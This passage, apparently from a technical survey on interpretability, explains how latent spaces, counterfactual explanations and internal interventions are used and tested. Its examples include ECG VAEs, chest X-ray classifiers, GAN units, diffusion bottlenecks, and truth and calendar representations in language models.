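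To choose the size of the neighbourhoods, the tool draws balls of increasing radius around data points and measures how far the points inside spread along each principal direction. Spread that grows in proportion to the radius indicates a real dimension of the data, spread that grows with the square of the radius indicates curvature, and spread that stays roughly constant indicates noise. For a set of wild animal faces in a 512-dimensional space, the tool estimated that the data had five dimensions.

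Unlike single coordinates, principal components rotate with the latent space. The rotation from (3, 4) to (5, 0) would change the numbers that describe a component but not the images along it. Stretching the space can still change the components, and when two of them have equal variance, their directions within their plane are arbitrary. A component's name also applies only within its neighbourhood, since the first component may change fur colour among lions and something else among foxes.

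Li and colleagues found that six local components represented the animal faces with less error than eight global ones. This is a fairly easy test for the local method because it fits a new set of directions to each neighbourhood. The researchers then asked 15 university students to recreate six target images with LatentGandr and six with GANSlider, an earlier tool that offers one slider per global component. Both tools had eight dimensions.

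The final images were about equally close to the targets in StyleGAN2's style space, but LatentGandr took more interactions and more time. Li and colleagues had the impression from examples that some of LatentGandr's images looked more like the target despite a larger measured distance. Participants found LatentGandr easier to start with and GANSlider more intuitive for fine adjustments. With both tools, they found it slightly unclear which visual features each control changed, especially when one slider altered several at once, and some asked for labels such as "ears" or "eyes".

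## Explaining a classification through a latent space

A named direction describes how a generative model's output can vary. To explain a classification, a researcher also has to show that the classifier responds to that variation. Researchers use latent spaces in such explanations in two ways, each with its own weaknesses.

In one design, the classifier takes the latent vector as its input. An encoder turns a heartbeat into, say, 80 numbers, the classifier makes its prediction from them, and the decoder generates heartbeats that show what each number represents. In the other, the classifier takes the original image or signal. The researcher uses a generative proxy to alter this input until the classifier's output changes, and treats the alteration as the explanation.

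### Classifiers that read the latent vector

The simplest classifier of this kind is logistic regression, which adds up the latent coordinates with a weight for each:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

Suppose w₁ is 0.8 and a patient's heartbeat has z₁ = 2. The coordinate then adds 1.6 to the left-hand side, which multiplies the odds by about 5 compared with z₁ = 0. If a traversal of z₁ shows the main spike of the heartbeat widening, the researcher can report how much a wide spike counted towards the prediction.

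The weights describe exactly how the latent vector determines the prediction, because they are the classifier. The traversal is a less reliable guide to what z₁ represents, because the decoder generates it, whereas the encoder computes z₁ from the recorded heartbeat. If z₁ also responds to electrical noise from muscles, and the decoder never reproduces that noise, the traversal will show only part of what changes the prediction. A researcher can check this by widening the spike in some real recordings, adding noise to others, and encoding them again to see which change affects z₁.

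If the classifier is a nonlinear network, it has no single weight per coordinate, and the explanation can fail to match how it classifies. In *A deep learning latent variable model to identify children with autism*, Milano, Simeoli and colleagues (2023) recorded the finger movements of 60 children, half of them diagnosed with autism, as they dragged cards across a tablet. They described each task by 12 features, such as mean speed and maximum acceleration. They trained a VAE with two latent coordinates together with a small network that predicted the diagnosis from the latent vector. Because the labels were used in training, clear separation of the groups in the plot was unsurprising, as with the brain recordings described earlier. Average accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation was 91.2%. However, each child contributed 25 tasks, and Milano and colleagues do not report keeping a child's tasks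 in the same fold, so the network may have been tested on children it had trained on.

To find out which features mattered, they fitted one Gaussian to the latent vectors of each group, changed one feature at a time, and recorded how the probability density under each Gaussian changed. They used the Gaussians instead of the trained predictor because the predictor might misjudge children who landed in unfamiliar parts of the latent space. But this means their findings, such as that a higher maximum acceleration points towards autism, describe the Gaussians and not the predictor that achieved the 91.2%. Running both on the same altered inputs would show how closely the two agree. Changing one feature alone can also create impossible movements, such as one whose maximum speed is below its mean speed.

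### Heartbeats in 80 numbers

*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this design. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from several angles, called leads. Each beat has a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike called the QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover.

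Patlatzoglou and colleagues used 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients at a Boston hospital and added 2,202,555 ECGs from primary care in Brazil for their largest VAE. Software aligned the beats in each recording and took their median, which gave one typical beat of 1.2 seconds in eight leads. This step cut a ten-second recording from 32,768 values to 4,096. It also discarded the rhythm and anything that happened in only a few beats.

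Their VAE objective uses the same penalty as bfVAE, β|D_KL − C|. They set β to 10 and raised C slowly from 0 to a target, so that training would first find a few separate factors and then add finer ones. They counted a coordinate as informative if its KL term exceeded 0.1, and confirmed that removing the others did not affect reconstruction. To measure what the extra capacity added, they predicted each patient's age from the latent vectors with a linear model and a small nonlinear network.

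| Information in the latent vector (nats) | Informative coordinates | Reconstruction error (mV) | Age error, linear model (years) | Age error, nonlinear network (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 10.07 | 8.52 |
| 250 (with the Brazilian data) | 80 | 0.006 | 10.04 | 8.38 |

Even the 25-nat model's reconstructions had a median correlation of 0.98 with the original beats. Yet they missed the height of some QRS peaks and the shape of some T waves, and the nonlinear network's error in predicting age fell by more than a year as capacity grew. A reconstruction can therefore look nearly perfect and still lack details that a classifier needs. But the largest model requires a reader to interpret 80 traversals instead of 18.

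Each traversal moved one coordinate from −5 to 5 with the others held at 0, so it shows changes to one standard beat, not to an individual patient's. Across models of different capacity, the leading coordinates seemed to represent the same ECG features, with subtler variations in the larger models.

### From a label back to a heartbeat

A linear model gives a prediction for a heartbeat, but it doesn't give a heartbeat for a prediction, since many latent vectors lead to the same predicted age. To get both directions, Patlatzoglou and colleagues used a symbol-concept association network (SCAN), a second VAE whose input is a label instead of an ECG. Its training maximises

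$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y|z_y)] - \beta D_{KL}(q(z_y|y)\,\|\,p(z_y)) - \lambda D_{KL}(q(z_x|x)\,\|\,q(z_y|y))$$

Here y is the label, such as an age. SCAN's encoder assigns it the latent distribution q(z_y|y), and the original VAE, which stays fixed, assigns the distribution q(z_x|x) to a heartbeat x with that label. The first term rewards SCAN for recovering the label from the latent vector, and the second keeps SCAN's distributions close to the prior.

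The last term, with a weight λ of 10, links the two latent spaces. On its own, it is smallest when the distribution for an age is centred on the average position of all heartbeats from people of that age and covers their spread. Coordinates that are consistent within an age group therefore get a narrow distribution, while coordinates unrelated to age stay close to the prior.

To draw a typical heartbeat for an age, the researcher passes the age through SCAN's encoder and then the VAE's decoder. Predicting an age from a heartbeat uses the VAE's encoder and then SCAN's decoder. The method also needed relatively few labelled ECGs, which helps with rare diseases.

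The decoded heartbeats were consistent with cardiology. As age increased, the QRS complex became lower and wider, the PR and QT intervals lengthened, and the heart's electrical axis shifted to the left. Men had taller T waves than women. A higher risk of death within five years was associated with wider QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves, and the loss of visible P waves. Other researchers look for support outside the model. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, for example, takes a genetic approach, which a later section covers.

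Patlatzoglou and colleagues conclude that SCAN meets the fidelity requirement. Their conclusion is convincing for SCAN's description of the population, but less so for its predictions, because one network predicts a clinical factor from the latent coordinates and another predicts the coordinates from the factor. If two coordinates both rise with age because they are correlated, but SCAN's decoder uses only one to predict age, the decoded heartbeat for an older person would show both changes, although one has no effect on the prediction. The average heartbeat at 80 also includes the effects of heart diseases common at that age. The researchers acknowledge that such confounding can distort the explanations, and suggest training SCAN on several clinical factors at once to examine it.

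### The cost in accuracy

They compared six models on the Boston data. The black box is ResNet, a standard deep network. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model and input | Age error (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
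| ResNet, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ResNet, median beat reconstructed by the VAE | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear network, 80 latent coordinates | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 latent coordinates | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN, 80 latent coordinates | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The age error grows by 2.54 years between the first row and the linear model. Reducing the recording to one beat adds only 0.10 years, replacing the beat with 80 numbers adds 0.78, and requiring the model to be linear adds the remaining 1.66. Most of the information about age was therefore still in the latent vector, but in combinations of coordinates that a weighted sum cannot use. A more disentangled latent space might recover some of this loss. For mortality, the drop in performance is spread more evenly, with 0.03 each from the median beat and the VAE and another 0.05 from linearity.

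The split sizes imply that most ECGs in the test set were also in the VAE's training set, though without labels. If this had any effect, it probably favoured the latent models, so their true performance loss may be slightly larger. Some earlier work found that VAE features of median beats could match deep networks that used the full ten seconds. The new comparison is better evidence because it used the same data and splits for every model, but it covers only three prediction tasks.

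### Signals that the decoder drops

A classifier can perform worse on a VAE's reconstructions than on real data, which matters when using the VAE to explain that classifier. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained a ResNet on real median beats, then tested it on the VAE's reconstructions of such beats. Its performance fell by 9.15% on average, although the reconstructions were off by only 0.006 mV. Its predictions on the real and reconstructed beats had a correlation of 0.85.

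Each real beat x is the sum of its reconstruction D(E(x)) and a remainder r, where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The classifier was evidently using something in r. The decoder's output does not include r, so a traversal or counterfactual made by the decoder cannot show what the classifier used, whichever direction in the latent space a researcher tries.

Part of the 9.15% drop may reflect the network's unfamiliarity with smoothed beats. Retraining it on reconstructions reduced the drop to an average of 5.19%, which is a better estimate of how much useful information the reconstructions lack. The retrained network also did slightly better on real beats (by 0.73%), and its predictions on real and reconstructed beats had a correlation of 0.98.

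The missing signals are rare or small, such as pacemaker spikes or fine, fast muscle activity. Some could be valid signs of disease, while others could be shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. A clinician using the explanation to catch shortcuts would then see pictures from which the decoder had already removed some of them.

This problem also limits a design that lies between the two main ones. In *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension*, a neural network called AIRE-HTN estimates the risk of future high blood pressure directly from ECGs. To explain it, the researchers trained a VAE on median beats, fitted a linear regression from the latent coordinates to the network's score, and visualised the three most significant coordinates. The share of the score's variation that the regression reproduces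 is a better measure of its fidelity to the network than the significance of a coordinate, because with enough ECGs even a tiny effect becomes significant. The researchers also compared the median waveforms of the 1,000 ECGs with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. This avoids the decoder, but the network may not use the differences between the groups.

### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, introduced a simple way to use a generative proxy with chest X-ray classifiers. They needed only a classifier f and an autoencoder, trained separately. The method encodes an image as z = E(x), computes how the classifier's output on the decoded image changes with z, moves z in that direction, and decodes the result:

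$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

For small steps, the output changes by λ times the squared length of the gradient, so a positive λ raises the prediction and a negative λ lowers it. Decoding a series of λ values gives a short video in which, for instance, an enlarged heart shrinks as the classifier's prediction of an enlarged heart falls.

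Changing the pixels directly along the classifier's gradient would usually produce an adversarial example, an image with changes too faint for a person to notice that nevertheless alters the prediction. The decoder prevents this by restricting the changes to those it can draw. By the chain rule, the gradient in the latent space is Jᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and ∇f is the classifier's gradient in pixels. A small step therefore changes the image by

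$$x'_\lambda - D(z) \approx \lambda\,JJ^\top \nabla f$$

The factor JJᵀ depends only on the decoder. Suppose the toy decoder from earlier, which outputs (10z₁, z₂), is used to explain the classifier f = x₁ + 3x₂, which is three times as sensitive to the second output as to the first. The formula gives a change proportional to (100, 3), so nearly all the visible change is in the output that matters less to the classifier. A decoder that outputs (z₁, z₂) can produce the same images, but would give a change proportional to (1, 3). Two equally good autoencoders can therefore give different explanations of the same classifier, and running the method with both is an easy way to check whether they do.

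Cohen and colleagues found that the size of the autoencoder's bottleneck strongly affected the explanations. With a large bottleneck, the changes were scattered spots that did not clearly alter the heart. Smaller bottlenecks made the heart grow or shrink, but if the bottleneck was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. They chose a bottleneck of 4,608 numbers, largely by looking at the results. Large bottlenecks gave less convincing videos, but their explanations agreed better with boxes that experts had drawn around the disease, so the two ways of judging an explanation conflicted.

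They also checked whether the explanation depends on the classifier at all. They replaced the classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer, and measured how quickly the explanation's heatmap stopped resembling the original. The heatmap changed faster for latent shift than for three standard gradient-based methods. This rules out the worst case, in which the autoencoder produces the same explanation whatever the classifier, but the explanation could still be incomplete.

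The chest X-rays show the same loss as the ECGs. Passing an image through the autoencoder without any shift lowered the classifiers' outputs by 0.12 on average for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it. In patients with fluid around the lungs, one classifier's average output for that condition fell from 0.54 to 0.32, crossing the decision threshold of 0.5. In such a case, the video starts from an image that the classifier already classifies as healthy. Researchers should therefore report the output for the original image next to the output for its reconstruction. They could also add the decoded change, D(z_λ) − D(z), to the original image. This would keep the details that the autoencoder drops, but the explanation still couldn't alter them.

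### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

An explanation should make a reader more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues tested this with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. They chose 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six conditions that a classifier had predicted. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists rated every prediction twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once with the three gradient heatmaps and once with the latent shift video and its heatmap.

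Confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with latent shift (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions was 0.04 points higher, which is consistent with no change (p = 0.57).

The 2021 paper and a later abstract on the same study, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), report the same overall numbers but present them differently. The 2021 paper says that the researchers had expected lower ratings for false positives, that the result raises concerns about overconfidence, and that some of the labels may have been wrong. The 2023 abstract omits the concern about overconfidence, describes the effect on false positives as not significant, and highlights two conditions with better results. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by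 0.03. Both papers report that false positives were hard to detect.

Since each condition had the same number of images, the overall averages imply that confidence in the other four rose by about 0.1 on average for both correct and wrong predictions. For those conditions, the videos seem to have made the radiologists slightly more trusting whether or not the classifier was right.

Over all six conditions, the rise was 0.11 points larger for correct predictions than for wrong ones. With 240 ratings of each kind and the reported standard deviations of about 1, the standard error of this difference is roughly 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2021 wording fits the evidence better. Every condition also included an explanation, so the study can't show whether the radiologists would have done just as well with the prediction alone.

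The individual cases are more encouraging. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port, a small device for giving drugs, for a mass. The video made this obvious because the port shrank as the prediction fell. One radiologist also concluded that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. This shortcut is plausible, but it was one radiologist's impression, and testing it would require removing the tube from the images without changing the lung.

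### Testing a proxy with a planted shortcut

The surest way to test a proxy's fidelity is to build a classifier whose shortcut is already known. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, did this with faces by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. They used latent shift to lower the output of the combined classifier, ran the eyebrow classifier on the same images, and computed

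$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in the eyebrow classifier's output}}{\text{change in the explained classifier's output}}$$

In the example, the relative change was 0.01 for the original smile classifier and 0.97 for the one with the planted shortcut, and the eyebrows in the picture visibly changed. So the proxy can reveal a shortcut that its decoder can generate, though eyebrows are an easy case for an autoencoder trained on faces.

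A harder test used classifiers of land birds and water birds, trained on pictures in which water birds mostly appeared in front of water. The relative change with a classifier of water backgrounds was 0.35 for an ordinary model and 0.25 for one trained to avoid relying on the background. The second model was also much more accurate (AUC 0.92 against 0.69). The difference in relative change is in the expected direction but small, and the researchers note that their autoencoder had difficulty changing the birds because it was trained on a broad range of images. If a proxy shows no change in a feature, a researcher should first check that it can draw that feature.

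### When a changed prediction misleads

Most methods of this kind look for the smallest realistic change that alters the classifier's decision:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \text{ and } \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here x is the original image, to which the classifier gives a positive score, d is a distance, and M is the set of realistic images, represented by a generative model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that these conditions are too weak. A classifier's output has small, irregular variations even among realistic images, and a search for the nearest image that changes the decision tends to find one of them. The resulting image looks natural and changes the decision, but does not show what the classifier usually relies on.

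To detect this, they train a second network from a different random start to imitate the classifier, and count how many of the counterfactuals also change the second network's decision. The table gives their results for tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The first three methods are established diffusion-model methods, and SCE is their own.

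| Method | Changed the classifier's decision | Share of these that also changed the second network's decision |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% |
| DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% |

DiME changes the classifier's decision most often, but fewer than half of its counterfactuals transfer to the second network. The comparison favours SCE because its search, which uses the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, resembles the test. Even so, the other methods' low figures are a good reason to run such a test before interpreting a counterfactual.

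*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) states the requirements more formally. The altered image must be realistic, realistic images close to it must also receive the new class, and the change must point in the direction to which the classifier is locally most sensitive. In the toy example, the change (100, 3) fails the last condition because its cosine with the classifier's gradient (1, 3) is only 0.34. For real image data, nobody knows the exact set of realistic images, so the paper instead tests whether the change of decision transfers to a retrained model.

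### Medical counterfactuals since 2024

In medicine, the main advance has been in realism. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, combined a diffusion model with classifiers for diabetic eye disease to add signs of disease to photographs of healthy retinas, or remove them from photographs of diseased ones. Ten specialists correctly picked the artificial image out of three 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Five ophthalmologists judged whether retinas were healthy or diseased, and were right about 81% of real images and 78% of artificial ones.

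These results show that the pictures are realistic and medically meaningful. They are weaker evidence about the classifier, because guidance from the ordinary classifier alone produced lesions that were hardly visible. To make the lesions clear, the researchers blended in the gradients of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, so the final pictures reflect both classifiers. The second classifier was less accurate (74.35% against 80.67%, averaged over healthy and diseased images). When turning diseased retinas into healthy ones, the diffusion model removed lesions even with the ordinary classifier's weak guidance, presumably because it had learned what healthy retinas look like. A viewer can't tell from the picture how much of a change came from the classifier and how much from the diffusion model.

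In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the approach, which they argue explains one black box with another. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns that counterfactuals can fail to match the classifier's decision logic. Kelly and colleagues' alternative uses no generative model. For a healthy image, it finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased, identifies the pixels sufficient for that decision, and gradually moves a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixels' values until the decision changes.

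They compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. On the brain scans, their method changed 85% of the decisions while staying close to the original image. The GAN also changed most decisions, but its outputs were far from the originals and very similar to each other, as if it had learned one transformation that worked for every patient. Some of the diffusion model's images looked like a different sample. On the skin images, the generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

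The study makes a strong case that generators can add changes of their own, especially when trained on small medical data sets. But staying close to the original doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. A small patch that changes the decision could be one of the irregular bumps that Bender and colleagues warn about, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether their changes carry over to a second network.

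Kelly and colleagues use counterfactuals to audit one particular classifier, so they want to know if a meaningless patch makes it predict a tumour. Bender and colleagues want to learn which features the classifier generally relies on, and the same patch is a distraction for them. A researcher should decide between these aims before choosing a method, because a test that filters out fragile changes will also hide real weaknesses.

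Generative methods have become faster and easier to apply. *Merlin* (2024) uses latent shift on three-dimensional CT scans to see which features its classifier relies on, for example when detecting an enlarged spleen. *MedDiME* (2026) runs the whole classifier-guided search in the latent space of a diffusion model. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) edits medical images in StyleGAN's space of w vectors, then refines the generator's internal features to restore fine detail, and takes a quarter of a second per image. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses feedback from the classifier to move a VAE's latent vector towards "healthy". The decoded image then serves as the reference point for a heatmap instead of the usual black image, which no patient's scan resembles.

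Another option is to leave the classifier out of the generation step. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal et al., 2026) adapts a pretrained image generator to show how a patient's X-ray would have looked if one specified thing had been different. It then uses these images to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Because the researcher chooses the change in advance, the classifier's gradient cannot steer the generator towards an adversarial example. However, the method can only test shortcuts that someone has thought of, and the generator may also change parts of the image that were meant to stay the same.

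## Testing whether the model uses what the plot shows

A counterfactual tests a classifier by changing its input, but researchers can also change the values inside a network. They need to do this to find out whether the network uses a pattern seen in a plot of one of its layers, because the plot shows only that the layer contains the information. Suppose a layer encodes a smile in two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, but the next layer uses only h₁. A plot of h₂ would separate smiling faces from serious ones, yet changing h₂ would not affect the output.

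*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that in GPT-2, an early language model, the vectors for the seven days of the week form a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 evidently doesn't use this circle to work out which day comes two days after Monday, though the circle looks ideal for that. It answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, and guessing among the seven days would get about 7. It may use the circle for something else.

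A VAE traversal tests whether the decoder uses a coordinate, because it changes the coordinate and shows the new output. A scatterplot of one layer in a GAN, a diffusion model or a language model changes nothing in the model, so a separate test is needed to check whether the model uses what the plot shows.

### The intervention test

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal values. The test has four steps:

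1. Use the plot to predict an effect. For example, moving a vector from Monday's position to Friday's should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Sunday.
2. Run the model up to that layer, make the change, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. Measure the output for many inputs, including properties that ought to stay the same.
4. Repeat with random changes of equal size and compare the effects.

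The last step is necessary because a large enough change to almost any layer will disturb the output. But random changes are a fairly weak control. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any particular direction, so a change along it barely affects whatever the later layers use. A stricter control is an equally large change along another direction in which the vectors naturally vary.

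If the output stays the same, the model may still use the information. It may have a second copy elsewhere, or have passed the information on before the researcher intervened. In the weekday experiments described below, changing the vector at the day's token had little effect after layers 15 to 17, because the model had already copied the day to the last token of the question.

A successful test can also mislead if it puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose h₁ is 1 for Monday and −1 for Friday, but no later layer reads it, while h₂ is always 0, but a nonzero value would change the answer. A researcher gives Monday's vector the value that Friday's has along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This moves Monday's vector from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the answer changes because h₂ is no longer 0. The diagonal separates the days and controls the answer, although the unaltered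 network never uses the day.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns of such illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion also rejects intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the illusions it found in practice to its training and evaluation methods. In the toy case, at least, the problem is easy to detect, because swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone has no effect and h₂ is never −1 in a normal run.

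The effect of adding a direction at one strength is also poor evidence of its effect at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

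### Removing units from a GAN

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the test to GANs that generate pictures of rooms and churches. A generator computes each layer from the one before, and the picture from the last, so every layer must contain enough information to determine whether the picture has a tree. Bau and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a layer produce the tree.

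They first measured how closely each unit's activity correlated with the presence of an object. Each unit in a layer produces a small map of activity across the picture. They marked where the unit was strongly active, used a separate network to mark where the object appeared, and divided the area of overlap by the total area covered by either. If a unit is active over 100 pixels and a table covers 150, with 62 in common, the score is 62/188, or 0.33. One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables that varied in colour, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

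The result depended heavily on the layer. In a generator with 14 layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects, but many in layers 4 to 7 did. Units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Someone who examined only the first layer might have concluded that the generator did not represent objects internally.

To test whether a set of units U causes an object c to appear, Bau and colleagues forced the units on by setting them to a constant, and off by setting them to zero. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object appears:

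$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here s_c marks the places where the object is present. If trees appeared at 30% of locations with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.25. They also adjusted for how common each object was. There are too many possible sets of units to try them all, so they gave each unit an adjustable degree of intervention and optimised these degrees to get a large effect from few units.

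In the church pictures, switching off more of the selected units removed more trees while the buildings remained. This suggests the effect was specific to trees, since general damage to the generator would probably have harmed the buildings too. When Bau and colleagues switched the same units on in other places, trees appeared that varied to suit their surroundings. The units therefore cause a tree to appear, but other units help determine what it looks like.

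### Edits to the diffusion bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) made comparable edits in diffusion models by changing h-space, the bottleneck activations of the denoising network. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), a later editing method based on theirs, gives the formula. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image. The sampler uses this estimate once to predict the clean image, P, and once to compute a term D that puts some of the noise back. Kwon and colleagues applied the edit only to P:

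$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(\tilde h_t) + D_t(h_t)$$

Here h̃ stands for the edited activations, h for the original ones, and ᾱ rises towards 1 as the image becomes cleaner.

A change in the noise estimate moves the two terms in opposite directions. Suppose one step of deterministic sampling raises ᾱ from 0.50 to 0.52, and an edit changes the noise estimate by Δε. The next image then shifts by −0.72Δε through P and by +0.69Δε through D. Editing both terms therefore shifts the image by only −0.03Δε, while editing P alone shifts it about 25 times as much.

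A researcher who made the obvious edit to both terms could therefore see little change at each step and wrongly conclude that the model does not use its bottleneck. Editing P alone avoids the cancellation, but the sampler then no longer works in the usual way. The edits show that the bottleneck can control the content of an image, but they are less direct evidence of how much it does so in ordinary generation.

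The edit applies only to the early, noisier steps. According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), the model generates the high-level content in these steps. Haas and colleagues showed that attribute vectors work in h-space, for instance by adding a difference vector that produces a smile.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) plots the bottleneck vectors of paintings. The vectors clustered by artist, and the clusters stayed separate at four noise levels. The clusters alone show only that the bottleneck contains information about style. The paper also uses the bottleneck to guide new images towards an artist's style, which tests whether the model responds to that information.

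### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied whether language models distinguish true statements from false ones. They plotted the models' vectors for these statements and looked for a direction that separates the two groups. Their preferred method, mass-mean probing, starts from the attribute vector, which runs from the mean of the false statements' vectors to the mean of the true ones.

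They then intervened and made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They conclude that sufficiently large models compute the truth of such statements and represent it along a direction. The intervention is much stronger evidence than the plot that the model uses this direction, but it does not establish what the direction represents. "Paris is in France" is more likely to appear in ordinary text than "Paris is in Japan", so a direction that separates them could represent how probable a sentence is. True sentences that people rarely write, such as "Paris is not in Japan", can help distinguish truth from probability.

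Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would learn such a direction. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so knowing whether the text so far was true helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. On this account, the direction might partly represent whether a text is generally accurate, not only whether one statement is true.

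### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues found circles in larger models that, unlike GPT-2, could do some calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

To test whether the models used the circles, Engels and colleagues took the first five principal components of the vectors at the day's token and fitted a plane in which the seven days lay evenly around a circle. For each question, they moved the vector to another day's point on the circle. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions, so that no other copy of the original day in that vector could influence the answer. They ran 294 such experiments on days and 1,584 on months.

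They measured the average difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the original answer and the new one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference for days was −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the new day. It usually had more effect than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component swap left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the rest may still have encoded the original day.

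Their main baselines do not include random planes. This omission matters less than it would in a test that measured only damage to the model's performance, because a random change is unlikely to produce the specific day the circle predicts.

A second way of finding the circle, using a sparse autoencoder, gave a more robust result. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and Engels and colleagues had first found the circles by grouping similar entries. The plane found this way had a slightly weaker effect at layer 8 (−2.01). But at layer 6 it still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03, practically no effect. A plane fitted for one layer can evidently depend on details that another layer doesn't share.

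These experiments show that the models read the day or month from the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition instead of moving around the circle. To work out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from swapping internal values between questions. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the vector that held the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into an unrelated question about months, which should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. The researchers also inserted values from month questions into addition problems. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too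 large by exactly 100 as correct, and it never answered with a month.

They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero, a demanding control because it removes far more neurons, reduced accuracy only to 86%.

The circle appears at the month's own token and again at the final token in layers 22 to 25, but not at the final token in layer 18, where the model does the addition. Engels and colleagues were therefore right that the circle affects the answer, but inferring the method of calculation from its shape would be wrong, at least for this model.

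### Positions between the days

The circle through the points for the seven days also passes through positions between them. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

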